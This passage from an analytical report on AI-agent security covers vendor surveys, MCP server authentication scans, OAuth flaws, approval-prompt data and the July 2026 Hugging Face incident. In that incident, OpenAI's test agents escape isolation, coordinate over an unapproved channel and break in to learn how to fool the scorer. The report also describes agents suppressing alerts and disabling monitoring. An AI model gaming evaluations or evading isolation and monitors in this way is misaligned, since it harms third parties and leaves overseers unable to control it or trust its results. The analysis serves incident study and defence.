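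In the same survey, only 22% of businesses said they considered security to a large extent when buying software, while 38% said it wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. Among large businesses, 69% considered it to a large extent. Smaller businesses rely on the supplier's name in place of an inspection they couldn't carry out. This is sensible if big suppliers are safer, and it gives those suppliers a reputation to protect. It also makes it hard for a small developer with a very secure agent to win customers, a problem similar to Moore's worry about markets where buyers can't see quality. Buying from a reputable supplier doesn't protect a business that gives the agent permission to change bank details.

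Until 2025 the British government ran a separate survey that concentrated on larger organisations, which are the most likely to use AI agents. Since it ended, companies that sell security products have been quick to publish surveys in its place.

### Surveys of agent-level controls

Almost all the figures on specific controls for AI agents come from surveys that a vendor ran or paid for. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* reports a survey of 306 CISOs and other security executives in six countries, completed in June 2026. Okta sells software for managing identities and logins, including those of AI agents. The other main source is the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which reports an online survey of 445 IT and security professionals from September and November 2025. The alliance is a non-profit, but Zenity, which sells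 security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

| Control | What respondents reported | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 31% had formally adopted a policy on the use of agents | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Inventory | 47% were confident they could identify all their agents | Okta |
| Ownership | 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner | Cloud Security Alliance |
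| Permissions | 46% were confident they could centrally control what agents access | Okta |
| Credentials | 21% used shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions | Okta |
| Monitoring | 16% were highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Stopping an agent | 26% could revoke its access within minutes | Okta |

Most of these percentages are well below 64%, even though the respondents are security professionals. That makes sense, because it is easier to have some process for assessing AI tools than to know where every agent is and what it can access.

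The credentials figure is perhaps the most useful because it describes a practice rather than a feeling. Another 20% of Okta's respondents let whichever team had deployed the agents manage them. In the catering firm, that would be the finance department, which gains most from broad permissions.

The questions about confidence are much more subjective. Okta asked respondents how far they agreed with statements such as "I know where my agents are". The 47% figure includes everyone who agreed or strongly agreed, but fewer than 30% strongly agreed.

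Okta reports that German CISOs were the most confident about overseeing their AI agents but had some of the least developed controls. This finding rests on about 26 people, or 8.5% of the sample. Canada made up the same share, and the American sample was about 43 people.

Of the roughly 100 British respondents to Okta's survey, 36% placed their organisation in the "advanced" category, which means automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring for all human and AI identities. In the official survey, only 24% of British businesses using or considering AI had any security practices for it. Controls of this kind can't have spread that far in the months between the surveys. Okta's respondents must come from a small and unusual part of British business, or some of them overrated their organisations.

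There is some evidence that organisations rated themselves generously. Only half of those in the advanced category, across all six countries, said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes. Automated, real-time access control should make that possible.

Okta also concludes that organisations which invest in managing AI identities contain rogue agents faster. Its evidence is that 50% of advanced organisations could revoke access within minutes, compared with 26% of all respondents. But Okta decided which organisations were advanced partly by whether they had automated access controls, so the result is close to true by definition. To show that the investment works, researchers would have to sort organisations by what they had bought and then test how fast each could stop an agent.

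Vendors that sponsor surveys benefit if the gaps look large, because they sell products to close them. Respondents may want their own work to look good, but a CISO who hopes for a bigger budget has a reason to report problems. These biases partly offset each other, and the answers don't show which is stronger. Still, when sponsors with different products find that most security staff lack a full picture of their agents, the finding is probably true. The difference between 47% and 46% is not reliable, however, and neither figure should be applied to organisations in general.

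### How wording changes the results

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and 53% said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Only 8% said that agents never did so. In the same announcement, Zenity's chief executive describes such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". The only apparent basis for this is that 92% did not answer "never". That group would include anyone who had seen a single minor violation, and might include respondents who did not know whether any had occurred.

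The word "incident" is just as ambiguous, because the announcement doesn't define it. One respondent may have counted a blocked request while another counted only stolen data. Trellix surveyed CISOs about insider incidents, and most of them counted AI agents as insiders. If an agent deletes a customer file by mistake, one company may call it an insider incident, another may say the agent exceeded its permissions, and a third may call it a software fault and report nothing. Asking only whether an agent was linked to an incident raises the total further, since agents may be connected to most of a company's systems by now. Percentages from surveys with different definitions can't be compared, and they can't show whether incidents are becoming more common.

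Careful organisations also overstate their survey results. The World Economic Forum writes that 87% of respondents identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk. It had asked them whether each of seven risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year, and 87% said that AI vulnerabilities had increased. Respondents did not have to say which risk was growing fastest, so the 87% would include someone who thought that AI vulnerabilities had grown slightly and fraud had grown much more.

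Readers can catch most of these problems by finding the exact question, who answered it and who was left out. British officials publish their full questionnaire, so readers can see the difference between "planning" and "may implement". Readers can also easily check Zenity's "9 in 10", because the alliance's announcement includes the 8% it came from.

### What chief executives and CISOs worry about

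The World Economic Forum asked respondents which cyber risks concerned them most for their own organisation. Chief executives ranked fraud and phishing first, AI vulnerabilities second and the exploitation of software flaws third. CISOs ranked ransomware (where attackers lock an organisation's files and demand payment) first, supply chain disruption second and the exploitation of software flaws third. A year earlier, both groups had ranked ransomware first, and neither had AI vulnerabilities in its top three.

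Chief executives rank AI vulnerabilities higher than chief information security officers (CISOs) do, which is surprising if one expects chief executives to push for launches and CISOs to object. The World Economic Forum suggests that chief executives focus on financial losses and new threats, while CISOs focus on keeping operations running. These priorities fit their responsibilities. For example, if ransomware stops a company from shipping goods for a week, the CISO has to explain a very visible failure.

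But a ranking shows only the order of people's worries, so CISOs could be more worried than chief executives about AI and still place two other risks above it. The survey also included three times as many CISOs as chief executives, so most of the CISOs had no chief executive from their own company in it. The rankings may therefore partly reflect differences between companies.

When the survey asked chief executives about their greatest security concern with generative AI, 30% chose data leaks, 28% chose the growing abilities of attackers, and only 15% chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves. A chief executive who worries about AI may therefore pay for better phishing filters and ban staff from pasting contracts into chatbots, without checking whether the company's AI payment agent can edit bank details.

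The World Economic Forum also emphasises that AI vulnerabilities were the top concern among chief executives who rated their organisation's resilience as high, but came fourth among those who rated it insufficient. It infers that resilient organisations are more attuned to new technology. However, the percentages it gives for these two groups on other questions are all multiples of 1/27 and 1/16 respectively, which suggests that the groups consisted of 27 and 16 people. If a few of the 16 had answered differently, the order of their concerns could have changed.

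In Okta's survey of security executives, only 31% felt fully aligned with their board and top executives on how much AI risk was acceptable, and 46% thought their board saw AI security as something that helps the business. In the United States, 12% felt fully aligned, which is about five people. Okta did not survey boards, so the results show only the security executives' view, but they are what one would expect from the agency problem.

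In Okta's survey, 48% of respondents said their organisation put innovation ahead of security. The share was 61% among respondents whose organisations were just beginning to discover what AI their staff used. These organisations were also the most likely to be extremely worried about breaches. Many of them seem to know the risk and accept it, which a survey of awareness alone would not show.

### Budgets and priorities for 2027

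Zhang and Colby (2026), in *The New Security Agenda*, surveyed 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Of these CISOs, 87% expected their company's security spending to rise in 2027, mainly because of attackers' use of AI and the companies' own AI systems. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, so it would benefit from growing security budgets.

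A budget benchmark reported a month earlier seems to contradict this. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026), AI had become the main reason for new security spending, but overall budgets were barely growing.

The two findings can both be true. The 87% is the share of CISOs who expect an increase, however small. If 87 of 100 companies with equal budgets raise spending by 3%, nine keep it flat and four cut it by 5%, total spending grows by 2.4%, which could be no increase at all after inflation. The CISOs were also predicting next year's budget, which they don't set. A chief executive or board may approve less than the CISO expects, especially if they disagree with the CISO about risk. Next year's benchmark will show how accurate the CISOs' predictions were. Until then, the flat budgets are better evidence of what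 companies have been willing to pay.

If budgets stay flat, money for AI security has to come out of other security work. That might be reasonable for a company that was overspending on redundant firewalls, but it would be a bad choice for the many businesses that still lack basic controls, because limiting an AI agent's permissions does little good if an attacker can log in as the administrator.

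"AI" in these budgets also covers two different kinds of purchase. A company can use AI to defend itself, for instance by sorting alerts, or it can protect the AI it uses for other work. Zhang and Colby report that all seven of the most popular initiatives for 2027 involve AI, but the one with the most first-place votes was automating the security operations centre. Some teams put securing their own AI deployments first. The CISOs named quite different priorities for 2026, but they did so from memory, which tends to exaggerate changes.

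In the World Economic Forum's survey, 77% of organisations already used AI for their own security, most often to detect phishing. This use appeals to the person who approves the budget because it saves the security team time that a CISO can count. Limiting an agent's permissions saves no time, and its benefit is harder to see because it consists of incidents that don't happen. A rising AI security budget is therefore weak evidence that companies are adding agent-level controls, since the money may be going to AI tools for defence.

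Most of the extra money that Zhang and Colby's respondents expect would go to tools. Nearly half expect to hire more security staff, about half expect no change and 4% expect cuts. At about half of these companies, existing staff would therefore have to switch on and test the new tools.

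## Measurements of the controls on deployed agents and tool servers

Outside observers can sometimes check whether a control is switched on. MCP servers are the easiest to check because many are on the public internet and reply to any program that contacts them. A researcher can send each one an opening message and note whether it requires a login, without asking the owner. Agents are harder to observe because they mostly run inside companies or on people's own computers. The evidence on them comes from published code, tests of downloaded copies, and usage data that their makers choose to release.

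### A scan of 7,973 servers

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 addresses that might belong to MCP servers. They sent each address the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that all but one were MCP servers.

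Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone, with no login. Another 2,312 (29%) required a fixed key, which is a long password that works until someone changes it. The other 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

A fixed key may be enough for a developer who connects one agent to one private server. It works much less well for the catering firm's accounting supplier, because it gives the supplier's many customers no standard way to log in separately and approve what their agents may do.

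Some servers can reasonably be left open, such as one that only provides weather forecasts. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most seemed to be tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one gave access to a company's customer database. The company had meant it for internal use and had forgotten to add a login, so anyone who found the address could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers don't report the size of their sample, so we can't estimate from this case how many of the 3,233 servers expose real data.

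A count of open servers gives the same weight to a weather demonstration and a customer database. It also doesn't show who chose to leave a server open. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm weighs the cost of requiring a login against the expected loss, but this company doesn't seem to have considered either. A larger fine might have led it to check its servers more often, but a free scan and a warning email would also have fixed the problem, for less money.

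The scan also misses servers behind company firewalls, which FOFA and Shodan can't find and where a large bank would probably keep its own. Those servers could be better protected, because banks employ security staff, or worse, because the staff trust the firewall and don't require a login. So the 40.55% figure can't be used to confirm or refute what security executives report about their own companies in surveys.

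Even for public servers, the percentage is not accurate to two decimal places. Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of address and port as a server. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, 387 were duplicates, for example because one service had several addresses. If open servers have a different proportion of duplicates, the share of open services could differ noticeably from 40%.

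### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server tested. A survey of whether owners use OAuth would miss these flaws, because all 2,428 could truthfully say yes.

Most of the flaws concern how the server identifies the program that wants access. Before an agent can get a token, the server needs an address for delivering the result once the user approves. Many servers let any program register itself and supply this address, a feature called dynamic client registration. Of the 119 servers, 114 accepted any address from an anonymous program. An attacker could register their own address, then send a victim a link to a real approval page. If the victim clicked "approve", the attacker would get access.

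Two safeguards should make this harder, but they were often missing. The first, PKCE, is a one-time proof that the program collecting the token is the one that started the login. On 81 servers, a program could leave out the proof or use a weak version of it. The second is to show the user where the access is going, which 72 servers didn't do.

Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in all 119 servers they tested, which were about 5% of the 2,428 OAuth servers. They tested only servers that supported dynamic registration, because they couldn't automate the tests for others. That left 1,118, from which they removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict enterprise access controls. This selection excluded many of the servers most likely to be well protected. It also guaranteed that every tested server had dynamic registration, the feature with the most common flaw.

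Flaws of this kind are also common outside AI. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, which found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Among the providers that supported PKCE, 43% let a program bypass it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The two samples aren't closely comparable, but they suggest that MCP servers have made an old problem somewhat worse.

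Still, the tests found real weaknesses. The researchers checked each suspected flaw by hand and discarded 54 false alarms. They reported the serious flaws to the owners, and nine of those now have entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

### A second scan with a much higher figure

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes four smaller scans in July 2026. Padilla, an independent security researcher, gathered addresses from eleven sources, including FOFA, Shodan, code-sharing sites and directories of MCP servers. The scans confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla tested 414 of them for a wide range of weaknesses and found that 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

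Padilla at one point wrongly calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", since a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. The comparable figure from the first study is about 70%, the sum of the 40.55% with no login and the 29% with fixed keys.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Live servers found | 7,973 | 640 |
| No OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% of the 414 tested |
| No login or key of any kind | 40.55% | 23% of the 464 found on 21 July |

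The remaining gap between 70% and 92% could easily come from the method. Padilla did not test servers that answered the opening message with a demand for credentials, as a well-configured OAuth server does. If Zhou and colleagues had excluded four out of five of their OAuth servers for this reason, their figure would also have been about 92%. Their scan may have missed a few for a similar reason, since it kept only servers that gave a valid reply.

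Padilla found a lower share of servers with no protection at all. In the only scan that recorded this, 106 of 464 servers let a program use their tools without any credential. One possible reason for the difference is that some servers show their list of tools to everyone but require a key to run them, so the result depends on which step the researcher checks. The two studies suggest that roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the public servers they could find were open, far fewer than nine in ten.

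Padilla also counted 687 tools that seemed to let a caller run commands on the server's machine without logging in. The count relies mainly on the tools' names and descriptions, and some of the tools may run in a sandbox where a caller can do little damage.

### Servers that disappear within days

Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing from a scan three days later. Padilla thinks many were temporary, such as previews of unfinished software or programs on a developer's laptop. Some may have just failed to reply that day. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, although the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%, so the scans probably varied considerably in which servers they detected.

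Of the 41 servers with Padilla's highest risk rating, only 9 (22%) disappeared, compared with 43% of the rest. Padilla suggests that people depend on the high-risk servers for real work, which would also make them more harmful if an attacker got in.

Rapid turnover makes it harder to inform buyers. Padilla recommends that directories scan their servers and show which ones require a login. This would partly solve the problem that buyers can't see how secure a server is. But the results would need frequent updates, and a server with a bad rating could return at a new address with the same flaw.

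It also makes flaws harder to fix. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities, mostly to individual developers who had no process for handling them. Some fixed the flaw within a day, others didn't reply for weeks, and some had abandoned projects that were still running. Liability is unlikely to get an abandoned hobby project fixed. The company that hosts it is easier to reach, and Padilla wants hosting companies to scan for open servers with dangerous tools and warn their owners. This resembles Dourado's example of internet providers that disconnect infected computers.

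### What the standard requires

The two papers disagree about the rules, and each is partly right. Zhou and colleagues say OAuth has been mandatory for authentication over the internet since March 2025, while Padilla calls it optional.

The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), had no rules on authorization and left developers to devise their own. At that time, people mostly ran MCP servers on their own computers, where a login matters less. The March 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025), made authorization optional. Under this version, servers on the internet "SHOULD" follow the new authorization rules, which in technical standards means that a developer needs a good reason not to. Anyone who implements the rules "MUST" use OAuth.

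Later versions of the Model Context Protocol changed how authorization works but kept it optional. In June 2025 the maintainers required agents to specify which server a token was for, so that a malicious server couldn't collect tokens meant for another, according to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2025). The rules of November 2025 and July 2026 kept authorization optional, as does a draft from the end of October. Separate guidance from Model Context Protocol strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle users' own data, such as emails or documents.

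Leaving it optional is reasonable for servers like the weather service, but even a standard's detailed recommendations can spread a weakness. In March 2025 the maintainers recommended dynamic client registration because registering each program by hand "would create friction for users". Developers took the advice, often without restricting which addresses a program could register. This flaw appeared in 114 of the 119 servers. In November 2025 the maintainers began to prefer a safer method, and in July 2026 they formally deprecated the old one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Developers can keep using the old method for at least another twelve months.

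Mandatory wording doesn't guarantee compliance either. Since March 2025 the rules have required servers to check delivery addresses during a login, yet 28 of the 119 servers didn't check them strictly, and 15 accepted an address on a different domain. The same version of the rules required every agent to use PKCE, but 81 of the servers let a program skip or weaken it. Zhou and colleagues want the maintainers to turn more recommendations into requirements. That would make it clearer who is at fault, but nobody inspects servers for compliance, so many owners might not notice the change.

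Owners of tool servers are also slow to adopt new versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) notes that the July 2026 version was the fifth in 20 months. A voluntary standard can be revised more often than legislation, which is an advantage, but a small developer can fall two versions behind in a year.

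Changing the default settings would probably do more than changing the text. According to Padilla, the usual tool for starting a new MCP project produces an open server unless the developer adds a login. Padilla proposes turning OAuth on by default and requiring an explicit step to turn it off. The maintainers are in a good position to make this change because developers download their official software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol. The new default would have protected a forgetful company like the one with the customer database, and the owner of the weather service could have turned the login off in a minute.

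### Limits on what servers and agents can do

A login controls who can use a tool server, but not what the server can do. This matters most for the many MCP servers that run on the user's own computer, where internet scans can't detect them. According to *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), such a server can usually read or change anything the user can. A server for looking up maps could therefore also read the user's private files.

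Bühler and colleagues built a permission system for MCP servers, modelled on the one for phone apps. Their software reads a server's code, drafts a list of the files, network addresses and other resources it needs, and blocks everything else. They sent drafts for 96 popular servers to their developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes. The software also stopped most of the attacks in several deliberately malicious servers and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

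This looks like the kind of specific, cheap and neglected precaution that Dourado asked for. But besides the delay, someone has to correct the one list in five that is wrong, and a list that is too strict will break the tool. The developers who replied may have been unusually interested in security. Like a sandbox, the limits don't prevent misuse of access that the server needs.

Developers often publish the settings files for their coding agents together with their code. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 of these files from 10,008 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Fewer than 1% set any limits on what the agent could do, compared with 33% of the files for GitHub Actions, an older system that runs routine tasks automatically.

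Madatha, who works for a technology company and proposes a system to manage these files, says the comparison is only indicative because the program that searched for limits was unreliable and found just 31 files with limits. Some file formats, including the one for OpenAI's Codex agent, have no way to state permissions. Developers can also set limits in personal settings they don't publish. So the figure doesn't show that 99% of coding agents run without limits.

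Madatha has firmer evidence that developers copy these files from each other. About 10% were exact duplicates of files in unrelated projects, and in three-quarters of the matching pairs, the two files came from different organisations. Copying can spread careless settings, but it could spread a well-written template just as easily.

### Tests of four open-source agents

Pirch and colleagues tested general-purpose agents that people install on their own machines. They chose the most popular example of each of four designs: OpenClaw, designed to have as many features as possible; IronClaw, designed primarily for security; Nanobot, designed to have a small codebase; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw's kind of agent inside a protective layer. They measured popularity by GitHub stars, which reflect interest more than use.

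Several of the protections failed against attackers with only modest abilities. All four agents mixed trusted instructions and outside text in a single stream, which leaves them open to prompt injection. All four enforced file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who gains control of that code may be able to bypass the rules. Operating systems have avoided this problem for decades by keeping the enforcement of access rules separate from such code, and Pirch and colleagues argue that agents could use many of the same techniques.

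These agents also come with written security instructions for the model. The instructions work only as long as the model follows them, and text it reads later can override them, so it is a mistake to treat them as a control.

Pirch and colleagues conclude that running these agents safely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration. A user who sensibly picks IronClaw for its security could still end up with poor protection. They tested only four products, all free and open to inspection. A company that buys an agent from a large supplier may get better protection, but it will find that harder to check.

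### How people use approval prompts

Human approval is the control with the best usage data, most of it from Anthropic. The company's agent Claude Code, which writes and runs software, used to ask the user by default before taking many actions. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automatic check for many customers. The figures come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which Anthropic defends this decision.

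Users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But about a quarter of sessions with a user present started in a mode that bypasses the requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Nearly half had written rules that allow certain commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed almost anything.

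An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users may reasonably trust a tool that has worked well, or they may be slowly becoming less attentive, as the security operations manager described to Thurner and colleagues.

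In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

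The testers were working on a practice project, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own code. Still, this is much better evidence than opinions about oversight. The fall from 17% to 5% is an argument for the catering firm to check only the 90 riskiest payments instead of approving all 1,200. But 17% is also a poor result, so checking fewer payments isn't enough by itself. The clerk's phone call to the supplier is more promising because it brings in information that isn't on the screen.

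Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for whole tasks. They may have done so because they wanted different software, not because the plans were unsafe, but they were at least reading the plans. Users might therefore give more attention to approving one plan than to approving fifty single steps.

Anthropic's data from real work also favours the automatic check, but is less convincing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

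The benefit of such a check also depends on the model behind it. Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Without checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average, which left little for an automatic check to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 19% of the time without checks and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic review. The test is weak evidence about OpenAI's product because a competitor paid for it, and OpenAI has since updated its review. Still, a buyer who asks only whether an agent has an approval step would miss differences of this size.

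In this case the control spread without a law or a fine because it also saved time. Anthropic reports that teams using the automatic check completed about 25% more code changes, and it stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing that the check requires. It turned the check on by default for individual users and small teams, but at first let administrators at large companies decide whether to use it. Least privilege saves no time, so a supplier has much less reason to make it the default.

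## Security incidents and what companies changed afterwards

Anthropic's automatic check spread quickly because it also saved time. Most controls don't save time, and a company may put them off until after a serious incident. Kamiya and colleagues found that, on average across many firms, companies tended to strengthen risk management after a successful attack. A detailed report on a single incident can show which control was missing, who was harmed as a result and how soon the company added the control.

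In the best-documented incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for safety broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face is a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets.

### A hacking test that reached another company

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. The test has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have, since a model that refuses to attack anything can't show what it is capable of. Instead, it relied on isolation, and intended each agent to work alone on a closed-off computer with no internet access beyond an internal server that supplied software packages.

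According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks got around the isolation and exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this channel, of which about 700 joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

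Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI already used monitors, which are AI systems that read an agent's written reasoning and its actions and flag signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's own use of coding agents, but did not run on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

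That calculation may overstate the monitors' performance, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Even so, the failure to use them comes close to the kind of neglected precaution that Dourado asked for. OpenAI already had the monitors and used them elsewhere, but did not run them on a hacking test in which it had also removed other safeguards. Running them would have taken some computing power, and much of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face.

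### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they harmed Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message channel and saw agents reach the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the channel |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
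| 5 July | The package server had failed, and intruders had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed a shared key, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network led to evidence of the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI stopped the test, cut network access and informed Hugging Face |

The early July repairs addressed the flaws that responders had found, and the agents had internet access again within about a day of the restart. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

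The first three failures took up some OpenAI staff time and caused an outage, and few people outside the company could have known about them. After the fourth, which was public, OpenAI stopped some of its most important work for weeks. This is some evidence that companies adopt stronger controls after harm and publicity than after a warning. But the fourth failure also showed much more about what the agents could do, so a company that wanted only to learn from its mistakes might have reacted the same way.

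OpenAI describes a failure between teams, in which the people who saw the warning signs in May were not the people deciding in July whether testing could resume. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Responsibility for the catering firm's payment agent was similarly split among five owners, but at OpenAI the split was within a single company.

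### Who bore the harm

OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff responding around the clock, rebuilding compromised machines, replacing passwords and keys, and bringing in forensic specialists. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and accessed five customer datasets, the latter according to a later Hugging Face statement reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Losses outside the two companies were smaller. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) listed four accounts on four other services that the agents had used during the incident.

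When Hugging Face investigated the incident, it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. It switched to an open model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A smaller victim might not have had the staff or computers to do this.

Hugging Face strengthened its controls within days. By 16 July it had closed the flaws that the agents used, tightened the rules on what could run on its systems, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. It probably made the last change because the attack took place over a weekend. The company's quick response fits the Gordon-Loeb model, since it had borne the loss itself.

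The two companies also bargained, much as Dourado would hope. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI's executives and asked for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme that provides its models for security work. But the companies bargained after the harm was done, and both were prominent enough that their executives could meet. The owner of one of the four hijacked accounts would have much less leverage.

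A victim must also notice an intrusion before it can bargain. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, had asked Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.

### What OpenAI changed, and how much of it was finished

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running and sharply reduced its research machines' access to the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for customers. At the end of August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

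At least for a while, the serious incident outweighed the pressure on OpenAI to move faster than its competitors. On the day it disclosed its involvement, OpenAI accepted tighter controls "at the cost of research velocity", and a month later it described significant costs and delays.

OpenAI also began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all testing in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

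OpenAI's report also lists unfinished controls under the heading "Changes made". The company was still developing company-wide tools for halting tests and a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. Neither was in use by August, so less had changed by then than the heading suggests.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents. Hugging Face's own technical account, published four weeks earlier, was shorter but included code and evidence from its systems.

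Later evidence on the monitoring is mixed. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Later that month, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described a test in which two outside researchers spent three weeks with deep access to the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. They found several gaps, and that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when they began. OpenAI had written in August that its monitors already covered many such runs before the incident. The two statements might refer to different systems, but an outsider with only OpenAI's account could not have known about the apparent discrepancy.

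OpenAI said in October that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The August requirement had a lower threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have been describing only its newest models, so the higher threshold doesn't prove that it dropped the earlier promise. But a company can weaken a voluntary commitment through small differences in wording like this one without announcing it, and nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the earlier version.

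### What the first outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. The second time, OpenAI provided more complete data after they had pointed out gaps.

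METR later found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to obtain the solutions, as OpenAI had said in July. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They believed that the scorer would check how they had found each one, but OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores. Hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive for the attack.

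But the investigation could not establish whether OpenAI had fixed its security. OpenAI chose the dates investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes otherwise.

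METR took no payment, but it received about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Its work also depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting anyone in next time. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Accident investigators with a legal right of entry would not depend on being invited back.

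### Similar failures at Anthropic, Meta and Google

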